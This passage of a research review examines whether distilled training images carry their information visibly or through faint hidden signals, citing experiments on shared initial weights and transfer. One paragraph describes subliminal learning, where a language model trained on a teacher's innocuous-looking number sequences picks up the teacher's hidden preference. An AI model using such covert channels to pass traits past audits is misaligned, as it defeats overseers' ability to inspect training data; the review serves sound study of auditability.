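This argument covers only the first step, so Kitkana and Arora checked the rest of training. The student's steps helped with digits 78% of the time, though the average cosine between the two gradients was just 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance, but the student still matched the three outputs just as well. The student had therefore learned the digits from this slight overlap.

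This works only if the teacher and student start with the same weights. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a smaller network and measured 75.2% accuracy with the same initial weights and 9.5% with different ones. They also found that noise worked better than real digits as training images, probably because it activates a wider range of the network's features.

### How far visible content can be trusted

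In all these experiments, the model learned from something other than what a person sees in the training images. The information was in the soft labels, in faint patterns of pixels, or in outputs that only a network with particular initial weights could learn from. The clearest examples used random photographs, relabelled photographs or noise, so the findings may not apply to most of the distilled sets that people try to interpret. Many of those sets have hard labels, are made with a regulariser that removes fine patterns, and can train networks other than the one used to make them. Under those conditions, the visible content is more likely to be what the model learned.

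The choice of images does affect accuracy when the labels are hard. On Tiny ImageNet with ten images per class, Dey and colleagues found that trajectory-matching images gave 20.1% accuracy with hard labels, against 6.9% for random photographs. With soft labels from a teacher, both sets gave 26.1%. *DD-Ranking* reports a 30.9-point advantage for trajectory matching with hard labels on CIFAR-10, also with ten images per class. Distilled images must therefore contain useful information that random photographs lack. But the 2019 experiment also used hard labels, so this information need not be visible.

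A regulariser limits the faint, fine patterns a distilled image can contain, which makes the visible content a better guide to the distilled-data model. But it can make that content a worse guide to the full-data model. Ilyas and colleagues argue that constraints meant to make explanations readable hide features that ordinary models use. If a full-data model relies partly on invisible patterns, a smooth distilled image will leave them out, and the reader will get a clear but incomplete account of what the model uses.

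Transfer to other models is good evidence against the kind of hidden signal in the digit experiment, which disappeared when the initial weights were different. It does not rule out invisible patterns in general. Ilyas and colleagues used one network, ResNet-50, to make training photographs, and networks of other designs also learned from them. They conclude that different networks pick up similar invisible patterns because the patterns are in the data.

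Teacher and student don't need to share initial weights in all models. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) confirms the requirement for small networks but reports that it breaks down at larger scale. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a language model trained on number sequences written by a teacher told to love cats sometimes comes to prefer cats. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that such preferences can pass between models with different initial weights, sizes and designs, though usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, the corresponding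 figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

The best way to test whether a distilled set depends on invisible content is to remove that content and train again. An experimenter could round the colours, blur the images slightly or add weak noise, keeping each change too small to notice. If accuracy stays the same, the model probably didn't need the faint patterns. A large fall in accuracy would mean that the visible content is not enough, as happened when Yang and colleagues clipped the BPTT images to displayable colours. Training on random photographs with the same labels would show how much the distilled images contribute.

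Another approach is to change the model. Ilyas and colleagues took a classifier trained to resist small changes to its input and adjusted unrelated photographs until their features matched those of the training images. Ordinary training on the adjusted photographs produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly resistant to such changes. When they used an ordinary classifier instead, training on the adjusted photographs also produced an accurate model, but the photographs still looked mostly like the originals. Distilled images made with a resistant classifier might therefore be easier to interpret correctly, but they would explain that classifier and not the ordinary one.
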